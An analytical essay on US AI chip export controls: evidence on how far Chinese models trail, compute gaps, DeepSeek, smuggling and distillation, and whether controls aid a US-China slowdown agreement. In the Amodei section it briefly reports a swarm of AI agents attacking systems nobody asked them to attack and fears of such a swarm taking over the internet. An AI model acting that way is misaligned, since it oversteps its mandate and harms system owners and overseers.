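Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the method more than the aim. It argues that hardware was a good point of control in the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on it. Developers now also improve models through better algorithms, and countries gain from AI by spreading its use. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argues, however, that the country with the most compute can run the most experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements.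 Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, says that frontier developers need both compute and better algorithms.

Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to add limits on large training runs, the use of finished models and cloud access. BIS's November rule has since tightened the limits on cloud access. The commentary therefore supports Graylin's doubts about chip controls but not his wish to narrow them.

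The critics have a stronger case on allies. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their investments years ahead, but Washington wrote a worldwide rule, scrapped it, and then relaxed limits on H200 sales as Congress pushed for tighter controls. Countries that hoped to build their own AI industries have another grievance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* distinguishes telling a country it was never going to win from telling it "you are not allowed to try". Gorman agreed in the debate that a joint system with allies would be better, but thought it would take too long to set up. Much of the strain comes from sudden changes of policy, which the United States could avoid whether its controls were broad or narrow.

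### Trade denial as a penalty for aggression

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, a user called alesziegler argued that the controls weaken the strong taboo against countries invading each other. That taboo rests partly on the threat of becoming a pariah, a state that others largely refuse to trade with or invest in. Governments have mostly reserved broad restrictions on ordinary goods for such states, and alesziegler considers AI chips ordinary goods, with about the same connection to war as steel or oil. By denying chips to China, which it doesn't otherwise treat as a pariah, the United States has imposed part of the penalty in advance. China therefore has less to lose from aggression, and other countries may conclude that good behaviour won't protect them.

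The reasoning fits in one line:

deterrent = cost of the restrictions that would follow aggression − cost of the restrictions already in place

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full sanctions would do China 100 units of harm and the chip controls already do 10. The threat of full sanctions is then worth 90 rather than 100, so the argument is correct but the loss is modest. The loss would be much greater if Chinese leaders came to believe that the restrictions would keep growing whatever they did. The post's author was not very confident in the argument and said it might be too abstract.

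Someone who works on export control policy replied on the forum that countries routinely keep sensitive technology, including parts for fighter jets, satellites and rockets, from competitors without treating them as pariahs. The author answered that chips have far more civilian uses than fighter jets, and that the controls blur the distinction between pariahs and other countries even if China has not become a pariah.

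The historical record is mixed. The United States embargoed nearly all trade with China from 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, until 1971. But it has also restricted general-purpose technology in peacetime. From 1996 it required licences to sell computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries, including China, India and Israel. Another example is the 2019 lithography control, which Thornton defends despite criticizing the later controls. *A “Sputnik Moment” in China’s AI Sector* (Gu, 2024) cites the 2011 Wolf Amendment as a precedent, but the amendment is less relevant because it restricts cooperation in space rather than the sale of goods.

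So the United States has not reserved such controls for aggressors, although some of the earlier ones were milder. The 1996 rules let civilian buyers in those countries have computers more than three times as fast as military buyers could get without a licence. The chip rules set the same performance limits for civilian and military buyers, and put China in a country group with Russia, which has invaded its neighbour. But China can still buy most other American goods and Russia can't, so China would lose a great deal of trade if it launched an invasion.

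### China's objection

Chinese officials object to the controls as an attack on their country's development. After the November 2026 rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to govern business between other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and undermined market rules. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

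This rests on a claim to equal development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. If that is right, the United States has no standing to decide how far Chinese AI may advance. Beijing has also seen calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

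Triolo thinks American policy gives Beijing reason to see a broad limit on AI chips as a limit on China's economic growth, because China plans to integrate AI into 90% of its economy by 2030.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a two-track American strategy of tightening access to advanced chips while exporting complete packages of American AI technology, along with American security standards. Chen Hong of East China Normal University considered the November rule a hasty product of domestic pressure and rivalry between departments (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The same article reports that Chinese experts predict the rule won't curb China's progress in AI, but Global Times is a state newspaper and would be unlikely to publish the opposite view.

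Hurd answers complaints of unfair treatment by saying that China doesn't offer equal terms either. TikTok operates in the United States, but Google and Twitter can't operate in China. That is a reasonable complaint about market access, but it doesn't show that the United States is justified in holding back Chinese medicine or manufacturing. The military argument is more relevant, and the two ministries' November statements, as reported, don't address it.

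Beijing has used that argument itself. In October 2025 a senior Chinese trade official said China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". Triolo takes this as a sign that Beijing wants to aim its controls more narrowly at military users than Washington does. But he also describes China's system as a mirror image of the American one, with rules that apply outside China. He expected the rare-earth licences to stop production at electric-car companies. China evidently accepts that security can justify export controls, including those that apply abroad, and its own controls have hurt civilian industry too.

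## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. BIS issued the first ones in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so the controls began at about the same time as the boom in large language models. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Test scores show how far Chinese models trail American ones, but a gap can just as easily come from fast American progress as from delays in China. Chip counts show what hardware Chinese developers have, but that depends on their money as well as on US rules. The developers know what holds them back, but they have reasons not to be fully candid about it. A sudden change in the rules allows a comparison of before and after, but only if nothing else changes at the same time.

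### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The lag is roughly the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), while OpenAI's newest model scored 152. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for V3.2 runs from 141 to 147, which covers American models released between the end of January and mid-April 2025, so the lag could be anywhere from seven and a half to ten months.

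The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were tests that developers could not have trained on. The choice of test makes a large difference, as some of its scores show:

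| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Later Chinese models have done about as well or slightly better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model was level with an American model from the previous December. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and beat the best American models at front-end coding on the testing site Arena. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had nearly erased the US lead. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the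 US Frontier?* (2026) found that it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire puts that gap at about six months. Epoch estimates six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

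All these figures are based on models' public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why the gap can also look like 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It put the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A month later, CAISI measured a gap of eight months.

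Both can be right. Earlier editions of the Index took this comparison from Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the 2026 figure seems to have the same origin. Arena turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. If the best models score around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and the standard formula converts that into how often users prefer the stronger model:

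1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing its predictions, and the same lead would fall to 1.6%. Users also vote mostly on everyday requests, which good models released a few months apart handle about equally well. CAISI gives much more weight to tasks that only the newest models can do.

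Percentages from other sources are just as hard to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65. The last two figures, seven weeks apart, differ mostly because they use different scales, although Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests and American companies had released stronger models.

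Months are the better unit here because the controls are meant to cause a delay. But a seven-month lag doesn't show that the controls caused any of it. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no baseline from before them. And if the controls had delayed both sides equally, the lag wouldn't show it.

### How much computing power each side has

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. According to a tracker described in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put the American share at almost three-quarters in May 2025. The gap is even wider between leading developers. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times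 as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the compute the Chinese labs rent abroad.

From the historical relation between compute and capability, the institute calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, as ChinaTalk reports. That is what one would expect if the compute behind the best models, counting better methods as well as more chips, grew about thirteenfold a year:

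log 16 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months

The rough calculation that gave 21 months for Anthropic's scenario assumed that Chinese methods improved but Chinese compute did not grow. In this estimate, compute grows too. The institute thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures. The match is only mildly reassuring, because anyone building such an estimate already knows what answer it should produce.

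A lack of money explains some of the sixteenfold gap. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that scarce capital, along with the controls, limits Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The effects of scarce capital and the controls are hard to separate, because a company without chips can't serve many customers and therefore struggles to raise money to buy chips.

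A country with little compute can still produce an excellent model. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, then at the RAND research institute, compared chips to production lines in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many copies and its costs are higher. Heim therefore expected controls to limit how many people and businesses use Chinese AI more than they limit the quality of the best Chinese model. He also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but they didn't on Epoch's score.

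### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's releases of two AI models have shaped opinion on the controls more than any other episode. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general model. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best comparable model. Anyone could download both. After R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

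Much of the shock came from the price. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Even so, the training was efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4 had in 2023, and R1 scored far higher (139 against about 126).

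The H800 was one of the chips Nvidia redesigned to comply with the 2022 rules, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China until the October 2023 rules took effect.

Opponents of the controls saw DeepSeek as proof that the controls don't work, or that they had led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. There is some evidence for the second claim. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 so that chips needed to exchange less data, and overlapped the exchange with computation, which suited the H800's slow connections. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider pattern by counting how often programmers made their own copies of open-source language-model projects around major US policy decisions. Copying rose by 0.143 a week per Chinese-linked project and by 0.012 per American one. Chinese researchers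 also shifted towards compression and other ways of saving compute after 2022. But this is an association, and ChatGPT's release and the first good open models came at about the same time as the early controls. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could make the same savings.

Supporters of the controls blamed the gap in the 2022 rules, which Heim called a specification error. Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

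Supporters of the controls have the stronger argument. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 rules let through chips suitable for training, a gap BIS had already conceded by rewriting the rules, but it is weak evidence about rules without that gap. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, but repeated technical failures delayed the model and forced the company to return to Nvidia chips.

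### Smuggling, rented chips and copied models

If controlled chips still reach Chinese developers, a small gap between US and Chinese models shows only that the controls failed to keep the chips out. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimated that AI computing capacity inside China is split about equally between Chinese-made chips, chips imported under licence or before the controls, and chips brought in by evading the rules. The estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the apparent decline since then could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers became better at avoiding detection.

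In the largest known leak, which wasn't smuggling in the usual sense, TSMC made about 3 million processors for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimated that these processors were equivalent to a million H100s. Some chips counted as Chinese-made therefore came from Taiwan.

Renting was legal for most of this period. According to a separate analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, using data taken from American models.

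Distillation of American models, which means training on their answers, is harder to account for because it lets Chinese developers get around the chip shortage without obtaining more chips. American laboratories now use more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and is rewarded for what works. A Chinese developer can avoid much of that computation by training on the finished model's answers. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a published experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

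Early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and several of the leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from copying. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) correctly calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, but this doesn't show how much distillation helps.

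Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories vary. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks China's lag, which he and others put at three to six months, could almost double without it. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models itself, is more sceptical. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the real gains come afterwards. If so, Chinese laboratories need a lot of their own compute whatever they copy, and the controls matter more.

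Distillation can also hide the effect of a chip shortage almost completely. A developer that relies on copying can't match an American model until that model is out, and then needs some months to catch up. Doubling the developer's chips might shorten that delay only slightly. The measured lag would then stay near six months whether Chinese developers had somewhat more computing power or much less, and the shortage would show mainly in how many users Chinese companies can serve.

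Supporters of the controls can attribute any small gap between US and Chinese AI to leaks, which makes their claim hard to refute. Their case would be stronger if they stated in advance how large the gap should become once the leaks close.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang's remark is still credible because he had no failure to excuse when he made it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was even blunter in November 2026. He told investors that the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China" because every company now has less advanced compute, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Executives usually try to reassure investors, so his admission carries some weight, though blaming Washington is also an easy way to prepare them for a late product.

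The shortage also affects hiring. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories find it hard to attract researchers working in the United States, partly because those researchers would have less compute to test ideas. They would also earn about an eighth as much, which export controls do not explain.

Companies that only use AI are much less worried. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told The Straits Times that firms building applications had barely noticed the restrictions, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the best chips. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao in the state-run Global Times, accepts that the gap at the frontier could last "for quite some time" but attributes it to the cost of large clusters. The Chinese sources therefore agree that compute is short and that the shortage hurts frontier training most, but they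 disagree about how much US rules are to blame.

### The November 2026 rule as a test

The rule on remote access looks like a natural experiment because it took effect with little warning, on 19 November 2026, and cut off computing power that Chinese developers had been using for their largest training runs. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg has since reported spare capacity in South-east Asian data centers, which suggests that Chinese customers did leave.

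Lau expects Tencent to need more time for its next model. Alibaba expects cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Z.ai has postponed its next release, reportedly because it lost access to advanced chips. All three are consistent with the slowdown that supporters of the controls predicted.

The rule is also less than three weeks old. A large training run takes months, so no model that appeared in November can show the rule's effect. Tencent had only just released its Hy4 model, as UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model* notes, and Lau was forecasting a delay to the next one. Alibaba's latest results, which show revenue from AI cloud and compute services up 53%, cover July to September, before the rule existed.

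Other things changed in the same weeks. Nvidia voluntarily stopped shipping H200s to China two days before the rule took effect. American companies had also begun hiding their models' full reasoning from users and screening for distillation. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find workarounds, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling without the data. Any of these changes could delay a model. Alibaba's cloud business is also moving to its own chips, whose production won't rise much until 2027 or 2028, which fits its forecast of a recovery in 2028. Growth of 53% is hard to sustain under any rules.

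Lack of money is a poor explanation in Tencent's case, because its quarterly capital spending rose 225% from a year earlier, to $9.8 billion.

Comparing companies will provide a better test. Alibaba and ByteDance depended heavily on rented Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly training its next models on Huawei's. Alibaba and ByteDance should therefore lose more ground than DeepSeek if the rule matters more, but DeepSeek should lose ground too if the crackdown on distillation has the larger effect.

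The effect of the rule alone may be modest. The Institute for Progress had estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. By the same rule of thumb as before, losing a third of compute causes a delay of about two months (log 1.5 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.16 years). The delay would be longer for companies that did their biggest training runs abroad, since the third they lose contains many of the best chips. Tom's Hardware mentions a possible lag of nine months, up from three to six, but attributes the increase largely to the loss of distillation.

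### The Soviet precedent

Soviet computing fell behind during the Cold War, but after decades of study, historians still can't isolate the effect of the export controls. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to base their mainframes on IBM's System/360, a 1964 design, and their factories delivered the first copies in the early 1970s. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller describes how Soviet officials also ordered engineers to copy American chips. In 1985 the CIA found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors were appearing about five years after the originals.

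Miller gives several reasons for the Soviet failure, and export controls explain only part of it. Copying guaranteed a lag, because engineers couldn't tell from a stolen chip how to manufacture it, and by the time they worked that out, the Americans had moved on. Political interference made matters worse, and Soviet factories depended on military customers who bought in small numbers. They also lacked an international network of suppliers, partly because of the controls.

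Even the effect of a single well-documented leak was disputed. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making submarine propellers. American politicians blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and the Soviet navy was also receiving American secrets from John Walker's spy ring.

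China has few of the weaknesses that made the Soviet Union vulnerable. It has an enormous consumer market, competitive private companies and suppliers all over the world, so the same controls would probably do it less damage. The history of Soviet copying is more relevant, because it shows that a country can follow the leader closely for decades by imitation without catching up. If Chinese laboratories are doing the same, a steady lag of six or seven months is weak evidence of how much the chip shortage is holding them back.

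### How large the delay probably is

The controls have almost certainly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers. Controlled chips cost more inside China than they used to, companies have paid to rent chips abroad and to smuggle them in, and executives complain to investors about the shortage. They would have little reason to do this if chips were plentiful. As Heim argued, the shortage probably means that less AI is in use in China and that developers there run fewer experiments.

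How much later the best Chinese models arrive is less certain, but it is possible to make a rough guess. Microsoft spent about four and a half times as much in 2025 as Alibaba planned to spend on AI in an average year. If money alone explains a gap of that size in compute, the controls explain the rest of the sixteenfold difference, a factor of about 3.5:

log 3.5 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.49 years, or about six months

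If distillation has been recovering half of that, the controls had delayed the best Chinese models by about three months before the November rule. The comparison uses only two companies, and not all of their spending is on chips. The controls also discourage Alibaba from spending, which would make the controls' true share larger. The evidence is consistent with a delay of one to eight months. It is unlikely that there was no delay. A delay of a year or more is also unlikely, because it would mean Chinese laboratories would have been well ahead of American ones without the controls.

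The next year should provide clearer evidence than the last four did of whether the controls slow Chinese AI, because the US government and American laboratories have acted against rented chips and distillation at nearly the same time. Anthropic thinks acting against both could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the restrictions hold and Epoch still finds Chinese models about seven months behind at the end of 2027, supporters of the controls will no longer be able to blame rented chips and distillation for the small gap.

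## Whether slowing China helps or hurts an agreement to slow AI

Even a delay of a few months matters to people who want AI development to slow everywhere. Many of them fear that companies will lose control of their systems, and they think American companies can be careful only if Chinese companies are well behind or are slowing down too. Chip controls put China further behind, but they may also make China's government less willing to agree to slow down. People who share this fear therefore disagree about whether the controls bring a worldwide slowdown closer.

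### Slowing down within the lead

Until recently Dario Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI, because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that if companies had an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and spent it making them safe, they could greatly reduce the danger.

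He proposed that frontier companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei also set a limit on how far American companies should slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, quotes him as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. He argues that if American companies slow by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead and take the risks the Americans were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he argues, China could then dominate democracies militarily.

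The American lead in AI is shorter than the slowdown Amodei wants. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate that Chinese models trail by seven to nine months, so by Amodei's rule American companies could slow down by nine months at most, while he hopes for 12 to 24. He would make up the difference by slowing China with tighter rules on chips, chipmaking tools, remote access and distillation. In the passage Sputnik quotes, he expects these measures to widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years".

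If the dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away and a longer lead takes years to build, American companies have to get through the first dangerous period with roughly the lead they already have.

American companies may be able to use more of their lead than Amodei's rule implies. ChinaTalk calls the Chinese approach "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese developers copy American models' answers, but they also adopt methods that American companies have already proved and buy training data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the lead might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate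 it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with Beijing to regulate its own companies. This weakens the case for slowing China first, although part of the estimate assumes that Chinese developers remain short of chips.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

Amodei doesn't think the United States can rely on its lead forever. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that he told CBS the most important long-term step would be for the main developers to agree to limit the speed of progress. He said the hardest dilemma was that China might not accept a limit. He expects a wider US lead to help in reaching an agreement by giving both sides more room to negotiate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on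 AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be very hard to verify.

Amodei's position had not changed by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

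In the forum exchange about pariah states, the person who works on export control policy argued that controls might get China to negotiate. China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is worse, as it would be if China were losing the race. If the United States gave China equal access to compute first, China would be in a good position to race and would have no reason to sign. Similarly, countries disarm under the terms of an arms control treaty, not before it.

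The controls give the United States something to offer in negotiations only if it is willing to lift them in return for China's cooperation. In Amodei's November summary, they stay in place during the coordination, so China's main gain from agreeing would be a safer world. That may be worth a lot to Beijing, but China would get the same benefit from American restraint without restraining itself.

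In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) don't expect China to accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get limits on both countries. Unlike standing export controls, this threat is tied to a particular result.

China can apply pressure too. Kyle Chan told Bloomberg that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict rare earths, and that American data centers rely on many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. American leverage also shrinks as China learns to make its own chips. If Alibaba's production rises in 2027 or 2028 as it expects, an offer of Nvidia chips will be worth less than it is today.

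### Why Beijing might refuse

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", the same words the Biden administration used. A Chinese negotiator who takes that goal seriously would expect any agreement to keep China behind the United States, and would have to explain at home why China had agreed to it.

Chinese strategists also have the Soviet example in mind. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece in the American outlet Townhall, recounts a conversation in Beijing about how slowly Washington and Moscow learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The Chinese participant replied that this "did not end well" for Moscow. One remark is weak evidence, but it matches Chris McGuire's account of how Beijing sees arms control.

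An agreement also needs trust, which the forum post on pariah states says the two countries lack. The post argues that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China because it is so powerful, and that more controls add a little leverage but greatly reduce trust. It also expresses doubt that either the Biden or the Trump administration ever meant to trade the controls for a pause.

The export control specialist replied that the diplomatic damage was already done and that China would not forget it even if the controls were lifted. The post's author thought lifting them would still repair some of it. Similarly, share prices fell when Trump announced his tariffs in 2025 and partly recovered when he withdrew some of them, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. The specialist's point is fair for the controls of 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't cover new ones whose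 diplomatic damage had not yet happened, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Some critics object more to Amodei's language than to the controls. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Falcucci accepts that the case for controls may be sound, but thinks it unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. Falcucci would start from what both countries stand to lose.

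In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Beijing might then act against Taiwan or American companies before the lead became permanent. Paul Triolo makes a similar argument about war, but in Bauschard's version the danger comes from the controls succeeding.

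A longer lead also gives Washington less reason to accept equal limits, because it would give up more by doing so. In September, reporters asked Trump about working more closely with China on AI. He said he would rather not because the United States was so far ahead, and that a country in the lead doesn't open up and share, according to *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report from An ninh Thủ đô.

### When denial makes restraint more likely

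josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. A small game with invented numbers can also show when chip controls change that.

Each government chooses to slow down or to race. Each gets 4 points for safety if both slow, 2 if only one does, and 0 if both race. A government also gains points for being ahead in AI, or loses the same number for being behind. In the first column the countries start level, and one that races alone pulls 3 points ahead. In the other two columns, controls have already put the United States 3 points ahead. The US score comes first.

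| | Level start, racing alone gains 3 | US ahead, racing alone gains 3 | US ahead, racing alone gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4, 4 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 |
| Only the US slows | −1, 5 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Only China slows | 5, −1 | 8, −4 | 6, −2 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |

In the level race, each government does better by racing whatever the other does. If the United States slows, China gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If the United States races, China gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing. The United States faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, though each would get 4 if both slowed.

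In the middle column, the only change is that the United States has a lead. Both countries still prefer to race. If the United States slows, China gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. If China slows, the United States gets 8 by racing and 7 by slowing.

In the last column, China is so short of chips that it recovers only a third of the gap by racing alone, and the United States is so far ahead that it gains little from a longer lead. If the United States slows, China gets 1 by slowing and 0 by racing. If China slows, the United States gets 7 by slowing and 6 by racing. Each also does better by slowing if the other races, so both slow down.

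In this game, both countries hold back when neither can gain more by racing alone than the 2 points of safety it would lose. A lead doesn't produce that restraint. Denying China chips helps if it creates this condition for both countries.

Based on ChinaTalk's figures, it could be true of China, which would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. It is harder to believe of the United States, where officials from Jake Sullivan onwards have wanted the largest lead they could get, which means they think a larger lead is always worth having.

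If inspectors could instead catch any cheating, each government would compare an agreement with no agreement. If neither country is ahead, equal limits raise both countries' payoffs from 0 to 4 points. Once the United States is ahead, it already gets 3 points without an agreement, so equal terms that give up its lead add only 1 point. If the lead were worth 5 points, the United States would lose 1 point by signing.

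The bargaining argument for controls is that an agreement freezing the US lead in place would be worth 7 to the United States and would raise China's payoff from −3 to 1. But a permanent agreement would also end China's hope of catching up later. If Chinese leaders think permanent second place lowers their payoff by 8 points rather than 3, signing would leave them at −4, which is worse than the −3 they get from racing. Controls therefore make an enforceable agreement more likely if China can live with second place or the United States will trade away its lead, and less likely if neither is true.

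### What nuclear arms control suggests

In his September essay, Amodei mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the US-Soviet negotiations that produced the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Those limits came after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States.

In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it proposed putting nuclear energy under international control. It would have given up its bombs only once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

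By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, but the United States had roughly seven times as many warheads. That year they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither measure limited the number of weapons. Talks on limiting missiles began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, and led to an agreement in 1972. Even then, the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

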